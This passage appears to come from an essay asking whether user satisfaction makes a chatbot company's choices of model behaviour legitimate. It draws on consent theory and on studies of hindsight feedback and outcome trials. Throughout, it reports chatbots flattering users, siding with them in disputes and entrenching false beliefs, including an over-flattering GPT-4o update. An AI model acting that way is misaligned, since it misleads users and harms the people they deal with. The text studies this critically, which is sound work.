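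Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would have been the most forceful critics had they stayed. Their departure can also raise a company's satisfaction figures. If 70 of 100 users are satisfied and 20 of the dissatisfied ones leave, the satisfaction rate rises from 70% to 87.5% even if the product hasn't improved. Awan and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it, and suggest this may be because less satisfied users had already quit.

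Hirschman argues that loyalty keeps people from leaving at once and gives them a reason to speak up. The protesters who wanted GPT-4o back were loyal in this sense, and many had no close substitute to switch to. If a company hears few complaints and loses few users, its customers may be content, or they may have given up on complaining and have no easy way to leave.

Suppose two companies each keep 95% of their users from one month to the next. A new tool then makes it easy to move a chat history to a rival, and the switching cost falls from $8 a month to $3. The first company loses an extra 1% of its users and the second loses an extra 20%. For everyone in these two groups, their assistant was worth $3 to $8 a month less to them than the alternative. The second company could have discovered this earlier by building the tool itself, but had little commercial reason to.

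## If users are satisfied, is the system's behavior legitimate?

Suppose a chatbot's users like it, benefit from its answers, and could easily switch to a rival. The company still has to decide what the chatbot will tell a tenant about her landlord, or when it will urge a worried parent to call the police. If the company cites user satisfaction as proof of its right to make these decisions, it assumes at least one of three things: that only users count, that users have agreed to let it decide, or that serving them well gives it the right.

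### Who is counted?

A letting agent asks a chatbot for a letter refusing to return a tenant's deposit. The letter is so firm that the tenant gives up the $900 he owes her. The agent rates the answer well and uses the chatbot again the following month. His $900 gain is the tenant's loss, but her loss doesn't appear in any of the chatbot company's figures. Economists call this kind of loss an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction. Measuring the agent's satisfaction more accurately wouldn't reveal it.

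Satisfaction ratings also leave out the people whom users talk about. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who had talked to a chatbot that agreed with them were less willing to apologize afterward. When an apology was due, part of the harm fell on the friend or partner who didn't get it. That person couldn't rate the chatbot, which had only the user's account of the quarrel.

When a firm buys an assistant for its staff, the decision to renew reflects the purchasing manager's judgment. She may renew because the assistant lets her see what employees ask it, while the employees might want to get rid of it for the same reason. A benefits office may like its chatbot because fewer claimants phone, even if some stopped phoning because they gave up.

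A company that adds up messages or ratings gives heavy users more weight than light users. In a hypothetical example, 100 people try two assistants, A and B. Twenty send each assistant 100 messages a month, and the other 80 send each one ten.

| | Approval of A's answers | Approval of B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 heavy users | 90% | 60% |
| 80 light users | 50% | 80% |
| Average over all messages | 79% | 66% |
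| Average over all people | 58% | 76% |

A wins if the company counts messages, and B wins if it counts people. The 20 heavy users largely determine the result when the company counts messages, because they send 2,000 of the 2,800 messages each assistant receives.

People who use a system heavily often have more at stake in how it behaves, and a company could defend counting messages on that basis. But the number of messages is a crude measure of stakes, since one question about chemotherapy may matter more than a hundred about a video game. Choosing the weights means deciding whose opinion matters, which the data can't settle, and neither method gives the tenant any weight.

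### Have users consented?

If users had agreed to let a company decide, it would matter less how the company averaged their ratings. John Locke held in his *Second Treatise of Government* that no one can come under another's political power "without his own consent". Few people have expressly agreed to a government, so Locke also relied on tacit consent. A. John Simmons explains in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that for Locke, even lodging in a country or traveling on its highways counts as consenting to its government. A company might similarly say that anyone who uses its chatbot has accepted how the chatbot behaves.

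David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left, and who therefore doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying. Hume thought people can give implied consent only if they believe the matter depends on their choice.

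Most chatbot users are in a better position than Hume's man on the ship, who was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. They chose to sign up and can leave safely. They are more like the foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws, and who Hume thought gave the truest tacit consent to a government. But a new subscriber seldom knows a chatbot's rules, and the company can change them after she signs up. An employee whose firm allows only one assistant is closer to the man on the ship. So were the people who opened their GPT-4o chats in August 2025 and found themselves talking to GPT-5.

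Simmons gives a more exact account. To consent is to give someone a special right to act where normally only you are free to act, and you must do it intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily. Silence can be enough. In his example, the chairman of a company moves next week's board meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so the members have consented and must turn up on Tuesday. Simmons thinks that silence binds people in this way only under five conditions:

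1. They know that the situation calls for their consent.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting won't have extremely harmful consequences for them.

The fourth condition would fail if board members could object only by doing a back handspring, and the fifth would fail if the chairman had objectors imprisoned.

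A user who accepts terms of service actively agrees by clicking a button, rather than staying silent. The click is voluntary if she could easily use something else, but it is more doubtful that she knows what she is agreeing to. Few people read the terms, which mostly cover payment, data, liability and forbidden uses. Even someone who read every word would probably not know how readily the chatbot takes her side in a quarrel.

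Companies often treat continued use as acceptance of new terms, which is harder to defend. Joseph Raz thought that an act is consent only if the person does it believing it will change what someone else may or must do. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, an unsigned summary, gives his example of a park with a notice saying everyone who enters must follow certain rules. People who walk in usually just want to enjoy the park and don't mean to take on an obligation. Likewise, someone who ignores an email about new terms and then asks the AI for a recipe usually doesn't mean to accept those terms.

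A company could answer that users can agree in advance to whatever updates it thinks best, but consent to someone else's discretion has limits. One of Simmons's examples is letting a friend handle one's financial affairs. Nobody expects the friend to ask about every payment, but permission to pay the bills doesn't cover gambling with the savings. Similarly, a user who had read and accepted OpenAI's Model Spec, which ruled out sycophancy, would not have agreed to HH, the over-flattering version of GPT-4o.

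Updates that users aren't aware of fail the first three conditions, because users can't object to a change they don't know about. The same is true of A/B tests when people don't know they are in one. Announcing a change helps, because users who see the announcement know what is coming and when. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. But it was informing users of a decision, whereas the chairman had invited objections, so a subscriber who said nothing during those 15 days did not consent. The last two conditions are easier for a chatbot company to meet than for a government, since canceling a subscription is seldom a disaster.

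Good ratings don't substitute for users' consent. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of an earlier article, distinguishes consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act. Either can occur without the other. A board member may stay silent only because he is embarrassed to be the lone dissenter, but his silence still binds him. A thumbs-up expresses approval. At most, it suggests that the user would have agreed if the company had asked, and Simmons doesn't count that as consent. Similarly, someone who takes a bicycle without asking doesn't have the owner's permission, even if the owner would have lent it.

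Some philosophers defend tacit consent against these objections. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, proposes defining it as the absence of active dissent instead of inferring it from where people live. This definition might suit a well-publicized change that caused no protest. But OpenAI could not have used it to claim the consent of users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, and it seems to need an exception for changes people haven't noticed.

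### Does good service give a right to decide?

Simmons (1999) argues in *Justification and Legitimacy* that good results alone don't make a state legitimate, an argument that bears on whether a company with good enough results would still need consent. Justifying a state means showing that it is morally acceptable and preferable to having no state. Showing that it is legitimate means showing that it has a right to impose duties on particular people and make them comply. Simmons compares the state to a business, which doesn't gain a right to have you as a customer just because its existence is a good thing or because it treats its willing customers admirably. For Simmons, a right over you must come from dealings with you, such as your free and informed consent.

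On this view, the estimated $172 billion a year that Americans gain from AI tools helps to justify having chatbots, but even ten times that amount wouldn't give any company the right to decide how chatbots treat people. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* points out that a legitimate state can still do impermissible things. Similarly, a company with every right to set a chatbot's rules could choose bad ones.

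Many philosophers don't separate the two questions so sharply. Sleat (2015) writes in *Justice and Legitimacy in Contemporary Liberal Thought* that contemporary liberals tend to consider a state legitimate if it is sufficiently just, a view he questions. Kant, as Simmons reads him, argued that people can't enjoy their rights without a state, so everyone must join one and accept its laws. This argument doesn't help a developer much, because nobody's rights depend on ChatGPT existing. John Rawls required that a society's basic institutions be justifiable to all its citizens, and a 90% approval rate doesn't show that the other 10% could reasonably accept the rules.

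Developers can draw more support from Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy, but it depends on solving problems that people have in common. The letting agent's problem was how to keep the tenant's money, which was not a problem the tenant shared.

Raz's service conception is probably the best argument from results. It holds that an authority is justified if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. Suppose a woman avoids dangerous combinations of medicines 80% of the time when she judges for herself, and would avoid them 95% of the time if she always followed a chatbot's advice. On Raz's test, the chatbot's instructions have some claim to authority over her about medicines, even though she never voted for anyone at the company. They have no such claim about her friends' motives if she judges those better than the chatbot does. A pharmacist might do better to ignore the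 chatbot on both subjects. This kind of authority depends on the person and the subject, so a general approval rate can't establish it.

Her satisfaction plays no part in the test. She may resent the chatbot's warnings and still be safer because she follows them. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, the persona people liked least was best at sticking to correct answers under pressure. A company that wanted to meet Raz's standard might therefore have to choose a version its users rated lower.

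Raz allowed that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding well, as it plausibly does when someone is considering whether to leave a partner. Himma, in *Just ’cause you’re smarter than me doesn’t give you a right*, rejects Raz's test both as a reason for an individual to accept an authority and as an account of when states are legitimate. A passenger who drives better than you do has no right to take the wheel. Even if Raz is right, his argument covers only people who would follow the chatbot's guidance. The tenant isn't following it, so the argument doesn't explain her relation to the company.

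### Is a chatbot just a product?

A developer could object that questions of authority don't apply to a chatbot, because it can't punish anyone who ignores it. People who dislike a baker's bread can buy another loaf, so nobody asks what entitles the baker to decide how much salt goes in it. On this view, a chatbot's behavior is legitimate as long as the company's customers use it willingly.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, accept part of this. They think authority is usually not the issue, since it would arise only if an AI system gave people commands or made claims on them. They worry more about coercion, because the people who set a system's rules can use it to restrict what users do. Their example is an assistant that refuses to buy meat on moral grounds. As long as the user can easily buy meat herself or use another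 assistant, she isn't being coerced, just as a supermarket doesn't coerce its customers by selling only vegan food. That could change if the assistant became the standard way to shop and avoiding it took great effort.

The product reply therefore works for much of what chatbots do. A company does not need a public mandate to choose a default tone for customers who can go elsewhere.

But customers' acceptance doesn't settle everything, even for ordinary products. A driver may love a car with a filthy exhaust, but the law can still limit the exhaust to protect the people who breathe it. The tenant has as little say in the letting agent's choice of chatbot as a pedestrian has in the driver's choice of car. A benefits claimant can't switch away from the benefits office's chatbot either, however competitive the chatbot market is.

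Scale also weakens the comparison with a baker. Sam Altman told Tucker Carlson in September 2025 that he lost most sleep over very small decisions about how a model behaves, because it talks to hundreds of millions of people (The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Interview on The Tucker Carlson Show* (2025)). A year later OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users. If a slight change in wording led one in 10,000 of them to end a relationship, that would be 120,000 people. Many customers alone don't make a company resemble a government, since a salt producer may have just as many. But a popular model can repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations, while bad advice from one friend has limited reach because people get conflicting advice from their other friends.

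Chatbots also influence what people believe, including about chatbots. Markets discipline a baker because customers can taste the bread, but chatbot users may not be able to tell flattery from a fair assessment, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest. If a product affects its customers' judgment of it, their acceptance is weaker evidence that it deserves to be accepted. The influence can be hard to notice. *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Altman pointed out that ChatGPT's cadence and overuse of em dashes had already spread into people's own writing.

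Newspapers also influence belief, and nobody thinks a newspaper needs its readers' votes. But people do expect it to correct its errors, and they worry when a single owner buys up all its rivals. Similar expectations seem right for chatbots. The product reply refutes the claim that a company needs every user's consent before it changes the tone of an answer. It doesn't show that satisfying customers is enough when the company's rules affect other people or shape what millions believe.

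### Should a model reflect its users' views?

Altman's stated aim for ChatGPT goes beyond customer satisfaction. He told Carlson that it should reflect its users' "collective moral view", or a weighted average of humanity's moral view. He said his role was to make sure that OpenAI accurately reflected the preferences of its users for now, and eventually those of humanity.

If OpenAI did this, users would have some influence over the rules. But ratings and return visits contain little information about anyone's moral views, so the company would have to ask people about those views. It would also have to choose the weights, which can greatly affect the result, as in the invented example of assistants A and B. Including all of humanity instead of only users would change the result again.

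Answers to many moral questions can't be averaged either. In the same interview, Altman discussed whether OpenAI should call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company can't reach the parents. He thought this would be reasonable, but said that experts disagree and that privacy matters too. If 55% of users said yes and 45% said no, OpenAI could follow the majority or let families choose, but it couldn't average the answers.

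Carlson asked whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage as most Africans do. Altman replied that "there's a version of that", and said that users should be free to hold such views and that the AI shouldn't tell them they are wrong or immoral, though it might suggest another way to think about it. This principle of tolerance is defensible, but it came from Altman's own view of how a chatbot should handle disagreement, not from averaging what users believe.

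The Singju Post's transcript also shows that OpenAI doesn't rely on users alone. Altman said the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers, that it seeks public input on the Model Spec, and that users had sometimes persuaded it to allow things it had blocked. He also said that people should hold him accountable for these decisions, because he or the board can overrule them. That is more candid than claiming users decide, but most of the people affected can hold him accountable only by complaining, leaving or going to court.

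In examining what a democratic justification would require, Steingrüber and Baum separate the technical problem of getting a system to follow rules from the problem of deciding what the rules should be. Training on human ratings addresses the first problem. A company can use ratings to train a system to follow rules whether experts or the public chose them, so collecting millions of ratings doesn't make the process democratic.

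Reasonable people disagree about which rules an AI system should follow, and nobody has proved which are right, so a company can't defend its choice by showing that it is correct. Democratic approaches try to offer a political justification instead, that the people affected had a say in the choice.

One argument for them is that large groups make good decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns *n* voters who judge independently and each have probability *p* of being right. For an odd *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

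P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), added up over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is 60%, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. If *p* is 40%, it is right about 2% of the time. The theorem is therefore no help where most people make the same mistake, as they may when they take flattery for fairness. It also assumes that there is a correct answer to find, which, as Steingrüber and Baum note, sits awkwardly with the uncertainty that motivated the democratic approach.

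Another argument is that giving people a say prevents illegitimate coercion. Steingrüber and Baum say its defenders must show that setting a system's rules can coerce users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that rule by experts couldn't solve the problem equally well. They see problems with all four claims. Keeping several differently aligned systems available might prevent the coercion without any vote. The only rules people agree on might also be too minimal to regulate a chatbot, and some people could reject the justification for the voting procedure itself.

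These are good reasons not to expect too much from a vote. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public input and adding safeguards against monopoly. But their solution to coercion protects users who can switch, so it would not help the tenant. She would have a say only if the process included people like her and let them object to a rule that letting agents liked.

### Approval without elections

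Surveys sometimes find high approval of governments that nobody elected. Some respondents may say they approve out of fear, since criticizing such a government to a stranger may be risky. Chatbot ratings are better evidence in this respect, because clicking thumbs-down is safe.

Suppose, though, that a general has seized power, the economy is growing, and 90% of the public sincerely approves of him. He may be governing well, and it would be arrogant to dismiss what people say about their own lives. But Simmons argues that no government can gain a right to rule merely because its subjects feel loyal to it. If it could, it could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating them. Many oppressed people have believed in the rights of rulers who had only power over them.

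Hume saw that having power can also lead people to approve of it. People usually resent a conqueror at first, but over time they get used to his family and come to regard its rule as lawful. They then consent because they think the family already has a right to rule, and not because they think their consent gives it one. Users who have only known chatbots whose rules were set by the company may similarly take it for granted that the company decides.

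Surveys may show the same approval for an AI system as for an elected government, but voters can remove the government if their approval falls. OpenAI withdrew the HH update to ChatGPT when users complained, and brought back GPT-4o when they asked for it, but it could have refused both times.

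## Which measurements would be better evidence?

To learn whether its assistant serves people well and whether they accept how it behaves, a developer can collect much better evidence than clicks and return visits. But no measurement would give users the power that voters have.

### Asking again later

The simplest change is to ask users about the same answer again a few weeks later, when they have had time to find out whether it helped. In the earlier invented example, 80% of users approved of sound advice, and bad but flattering advice lost approval as users discovered it was bad. If 5% of users who got the flattering advice have discovered this on the first day and 30% three weeks later, its approval falls from 86.5% to 69%.

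OpenAI could have delayed each major update to GPT-4o by three weeks, because it released only five in about a year.

The bigger difficulty is that many people won't reply. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, and only 624 (28%) answered a follow-up in September. Diario TI's *Anthropic* reports that people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. Suppose 28% of users reply to a delayed question and 80% of them are satisfied. The satisfied share of all users could be anywhere from 22% to 94%, depending on how many of the others are satisfied. Paying people to reply would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help with people who have forgotten the answer or who have persuaded themselves that a decision was right because they made it.

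### Asking once the outcome is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people how a decision had turned out before asking for a rating, a method they call hindsight feedback.

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict what will happen if she follows it, and the advice influences her prediction. Suppose a TV is worth +1 to a shopper if it has the resolution she needs and −1 if it doesn't, while buying nothing is worth 0. The chance that it has the right resolution is 30%, but an assistant convinces her that it is 90%.

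value she predicts = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

value she can really expect = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

An honest assistant would lead her to buy nothing, which is worth 0. Training on outcomes instead of her prediction therefore rewards honesty rather than overselling.

Real outcomes take time to appear, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm to collect training data. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the outcomes without using the assistant's sales talk. The simulation may be wrong, but the assistant can't raise its score by giving the shopper false hopes.

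Researchers trained small models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customers. When the training used immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the value they got fell. The researchers then had 200 people shop for imaginary items with a set requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the item met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret.

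| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are so close that chance could easily explain the difference. An A/B test that collected only those ratings would have missed the gap of more than a point in the second ratings.

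This is strong evidence for purchases with a clear requirement, but advice about a marriage is much harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need a more adaptive method. Shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing new, so one whom the assistant had talked out of a suitable TV had no reason to lower her rating. The training barely changed the models' scores on a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better. They scored 0.685 before either kind of training, 0.667 after hindsight training and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings.

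Later work supports the idea that ratings contain forecasts. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished course of action by imagining where it will lead and comparing that with the best alternative. But the paper proposes a different way to learn from these judgments and doesn't show raters the real outcomes.

### Trials with outcomes fixed in advance

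A developer can also randomly assign people to different versions of its AI and compare outcomes, such as whether their debts shrink or their exam results improve. It should name the outcomes before it sees any data, because otherwise it could report only those that appeared to improve by chance. If an update has no effect and the developer tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one apparent effect is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

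*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can run such a trial. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, registered their plan and had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a summary of the participant's answers to a long questionnaire, and one had neither. The planned outcomes included how close people felt to the AI and whether they regretted what they had told it. Participants also did a task to test whether they would accept impossible suggestions from an AI when they thought plausible ones could earn them a bonus.

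People's views of the AI's competence and usefulness changed mainly because they kept using it, and personalization mattered less. Without a comparison group, a company could easily have credited its new memory feature for a change that came mostly from familiarity.

Outcome trials can also show whether pleasant conversations have lasting benefits. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which an AI that tried to build a relationship with people improved their mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided doing so. The advantage faded with repeated use, and the relationship-seeking AI did not improve psychological or social health. A developer that measured only mood in early conversations would have picked that version.

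Small effects require large trials. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations if each group has about

n = 21 / d²

people. That is about 230 people for a difference of 0.3, but 2,100 for a difference of 0.1, roughly the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found after two weeks without AI. Few universities can pay for many trials of that size, but a company with a billion users can easily find the people.

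A trial lasting five days or a month, however, reveals little about years of use. The tested assistant may also be safer than the one sold to the public. During a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed their model making conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. That was right for the participants, but the results may not apply to a product with that fault.

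### Choices with better options

People can make a more informed choice between chatbots if they see how the answers differ. Suppose a user asks whether she was right to shout at her sister. The chatbot could show her a supportive answer and a candid one, explain the difference, and ask which kind she wants in future. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 55% of people chose the agreeing assistant, but the versions had no labels, so some people may not have noticed how readily it agreed. If 55% still chose it after an explanation, the developer could more plausibly say that users wanted agreement. If only 30% did, many people in the original experiment had probably mistaken agreement for good judgment.

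The wording could decide the result, since few people would choose something labeled "flattery". Some might pick candor because it sounds admirable and then go back to the supportive version. The developer should let users switch freely, then check which version they are using a month later.

A different experiment would test whether staying shows acceptance. A company could offer randomly selected users a free transfer of their history and memories to a rival. If 3% of users with the offer leave that month, compared with 2% of other users, the work of moving was probably keeping about 1% of users from leaving. The offer also advertises the rival, so some people may leave out of curiosity and come back. A regulator may have to require the experiment because the company would lose customers.

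### People who don't use the system

A developer can't reach the tenant who lost her deposit by surveying its own users. It has to find people by their role, such as tenant, teacher or benefits claimant. Anthropic has begun surveying the general public, including people who don't use AI and so are missing from user ratings, and plans to repeat the survey regularly. But the survey covers attitudes to AI in general, so it can't show how a particular version of Claude affects tenants, who may not know that a chatbot wrote their landlord's letters.

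A trial with pairs of people would be more direct. Researchers could recruit couples or coworkers who are in a dispute, randomly assign one person in each pair to a version of the assistant, and ask the other person how the dispute went. Both people would have to agree to take part, which would exclude many of the worst disputes. The trial would give some weight to the other person's experience, but it wouldn't give them a vote on the assistant's rules.

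### Experts who can stop a launch

Some faults are visible only to specialists, such as a dangerous dose that a pharmacist can spot but a grateful patient would miss. But specialists may achieve little if they can only advise, as OpenAI's staff found when they objected to HH. OpenAI's revised launch review allows such concerns to block a release. The company also consults a Council on Well-Being and AI and a Global Physicians Network, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

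Experts are expensive, they disagree, and they may prefer a chatbot that sends everyone to a professional. The overall scores on tests they write can also hide serious failures. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examines HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations used to test AI models. The paper identifies 332 about mental health, of which about 89 concern postpartum depression, 15 suicidal crises and only three psychosis. A model could fail all three psychosis conversations with little change to its overall score. Reviewers therefore need separate results for each kind of risk, and the power to block a launch over any one of them.

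### What developers and outsiders publish

By late 2026, developers were publishing much more about how their models treat vulnerable users than OpenAI did when it launched HH. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes safety tests for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI says work with more than 170 experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

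OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of responses, up from 86% for an earlier model.

Independent tests provide evidence of some of this progress. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes responded poorly to creative writing and role play about suicide.

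In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models on 809 measures of whether a model supports or undermines people's well-being. The models did what the researchers wanted in 68.7% of the tests of good behavior, but avoided bad behavior in only 53.1% of the tests of bad behavior. The best and worst models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding harm and 15.9 points apart on being helpful, so a test of helpfulness alone would miss much of the difference between models.

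These evaluations could catch a model like HH before its release. But they grade what an assistant says to simulated people, so they can't show whether real people were better off.

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That August, it said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It doesn't appear to have published any results, and no other major developer seems to report whether users remain satisfied with answers they received weeks or months earlier.

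Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is the nearest thing to a follow-up survey on whether Claude's earlier answers had held up. It surveyed people in March and September, but asked about their lives, not about those answers. In March, about 70% said their lives were going well or very well, according to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). Among those who answered twice, life satisfaction did not change significantly, but confidence in their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, that confidence fell by 0.27.

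Anthropic found no sign that changes in Claude use explained the fall. But the study had no comparison group of non-users, its participants were paid volunteers, and Anthropic wrote the questions, so the study can't establish that Claude helped or harmed anyone.

The study also measured flattery in real conversations. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that Claude gave flattering replies in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's in the spring. By September the figures were 1% and 0.5%. Companies could publish such rates from real conversations for every update, since a test with simulated users might not have revealed the difference between women and men.

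Some published figures are little better as evidence than the usage metrics they replace. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that in nearly half of the conversations where they saw a break reminder, they took a break or stopped within five minutes. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) presents the second figure as OpenAI's evidence that its measures work. But some teenagers would have stopped anyway, and estimating how many would require a comparison with similar conversations without a reminder. On the same day, Common Sense Media reported that in its tests, alerts to parents about suicide and self-harm arrived late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active.

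Outside researchers could resolve more of these disputes if they had better data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups designed their own studies of Claude use. Anthropic collected the data and gave them aggregate results to analyze, so the groups still depended on the company for their evidence.

### A launch decision

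Suppose a developer tests a new version of its assistant. The thumbs-up rate rises from 80% to 83%, and the share of users who return on a given day rises from 50% to 51%.

The developer can start by separating the ratings it already has by type of work. Say 70% of ratings concern work that users can check, such as code, and 30% concern personal advice. The overall gain could come from a rise of about 4.3 points for checkable work and no change for personal advice, which would be fairly good evidence of better service. It could also come from a rise of 10 points for personal advice alone, which might only reflect flattery. The rise in daily return doesn't distinguish between these cases, and in Anthropic's study, how much people used AI was almost unrelated to their well-being.

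The developer then runs a longer trial. The table gives two invented sets of results, both consistent with the same early figures.

| | Old version | New version if it serves people better | New version if it mainly pleases them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on the day | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Approval of the same answers three weeks later | 74% | 78% | 70% |
| Users who say that acting on the advice worked out | 60% | 64% | 55% |
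| Users who still prefer its answer after seeing a candid one | 65% | 69% | 50% |
| Test conversations in which it backs a user who is in the wrong | 20% | 18% | 35% |
| Other people in users' disputes who say they were treated fairly | 55% | 56% | 47% |

With 2,000 replies for each version, chance alone would rarely make approval after three weeks differ by more than about 3 points. A rise to 78% would therefore support launching the new version, and a fall to 70% would be a good reason to withhold it, even though users liked it more at first.

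Real results will often conflict. If users do better but the people they deal with do worse, the new version may be writing more effective threats, and the developer should fix that before launch. If outcomes improve but daily return falls to 48%, users may be solving their problems in fewer visits, and the developer should launch anyway. A serious failure in tests with suicidal or delusional users should block the launch whatever the averages are. The developer should write these rules down before the trial, when it doesn't yet know which rule would favor the version it wants to release.

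### Is this paternalism?

A critic could object that users have already judged the assistant, and that a developer who keeps looking for other evidence is overruling them. Someone who asks for comfort after a bad day may know that she is getting comfort rather than advice. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings for risky conversations could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. They also warn that an assistant can disempower users by replacing their values with its own, even if its intentions are good.

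The objection is strongest when experts choose the outcomes. The models tested on ImpactBench scored worst on supporting people's learning and skills. But a man who needs a cover letter by six o'clock may not want to become a better writer, and an assistant that insisted on teaching him would score better while helping him less. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also found that the models' rankings changed with the weights given to different measures, so whoever sets the weights partly controls which model ranks first.

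Delayed and informed judgments are different because they are still the user's own. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the same shoppers gave both ratings, and they knew more about their purchase the second time. Giving the second rating more weight respects their judgment and comes closer to meeting the evidential account's condition that people have true beliefs about their options.

The developer still decides when to ask users, and the timing can change their answer. Someone who gives up smoking on a chatbot's advice may be miserable after a week and grateful after a year. Users could have more control if they said at the start what they hoped to achieve. According to Diario TI, Anthropic is testing a feature that lets people tell Claude how they want to interact with it, and will measure whether this makes their use more deliberate.

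But delayed judgments don't help when the assistant has changed what the user believes. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. A man who thinks his brother is spying on him may be even more grateful to the chatbot three weeks later. He may take the fact that his brother has stopped speaking to him as proof, and if he sees a candid answer, he may conclude that whoever wrote it is part of the plot.

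A randomized trial can detect this without relying on his opinion of the chatbot. Suppose 0.05% of people with the old version and 0.10% with the new one come to believe in such a plot. With about 63,000 people in each group, the trial would have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, even if every believer clicked thumbs-up. Someone other than the user would have to decide which beliefs were false, which is easier for a belief about a hidden camera than for a political opinion.

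Changes in values are even harder to evaluate. A chatbot might gradually persuade a woman to put her career before her family without her making any factual mistake. If she would have been appalled a year ago and is grateful now, asking her again next year won't settle whether the chatbot served her well. With her permission, researchers could read the conversations to see whether the chatbot gave her reasons she could examine or wore down her doubts with praise. But they would then be judging her change of mind for her, which is what the critic objected to.
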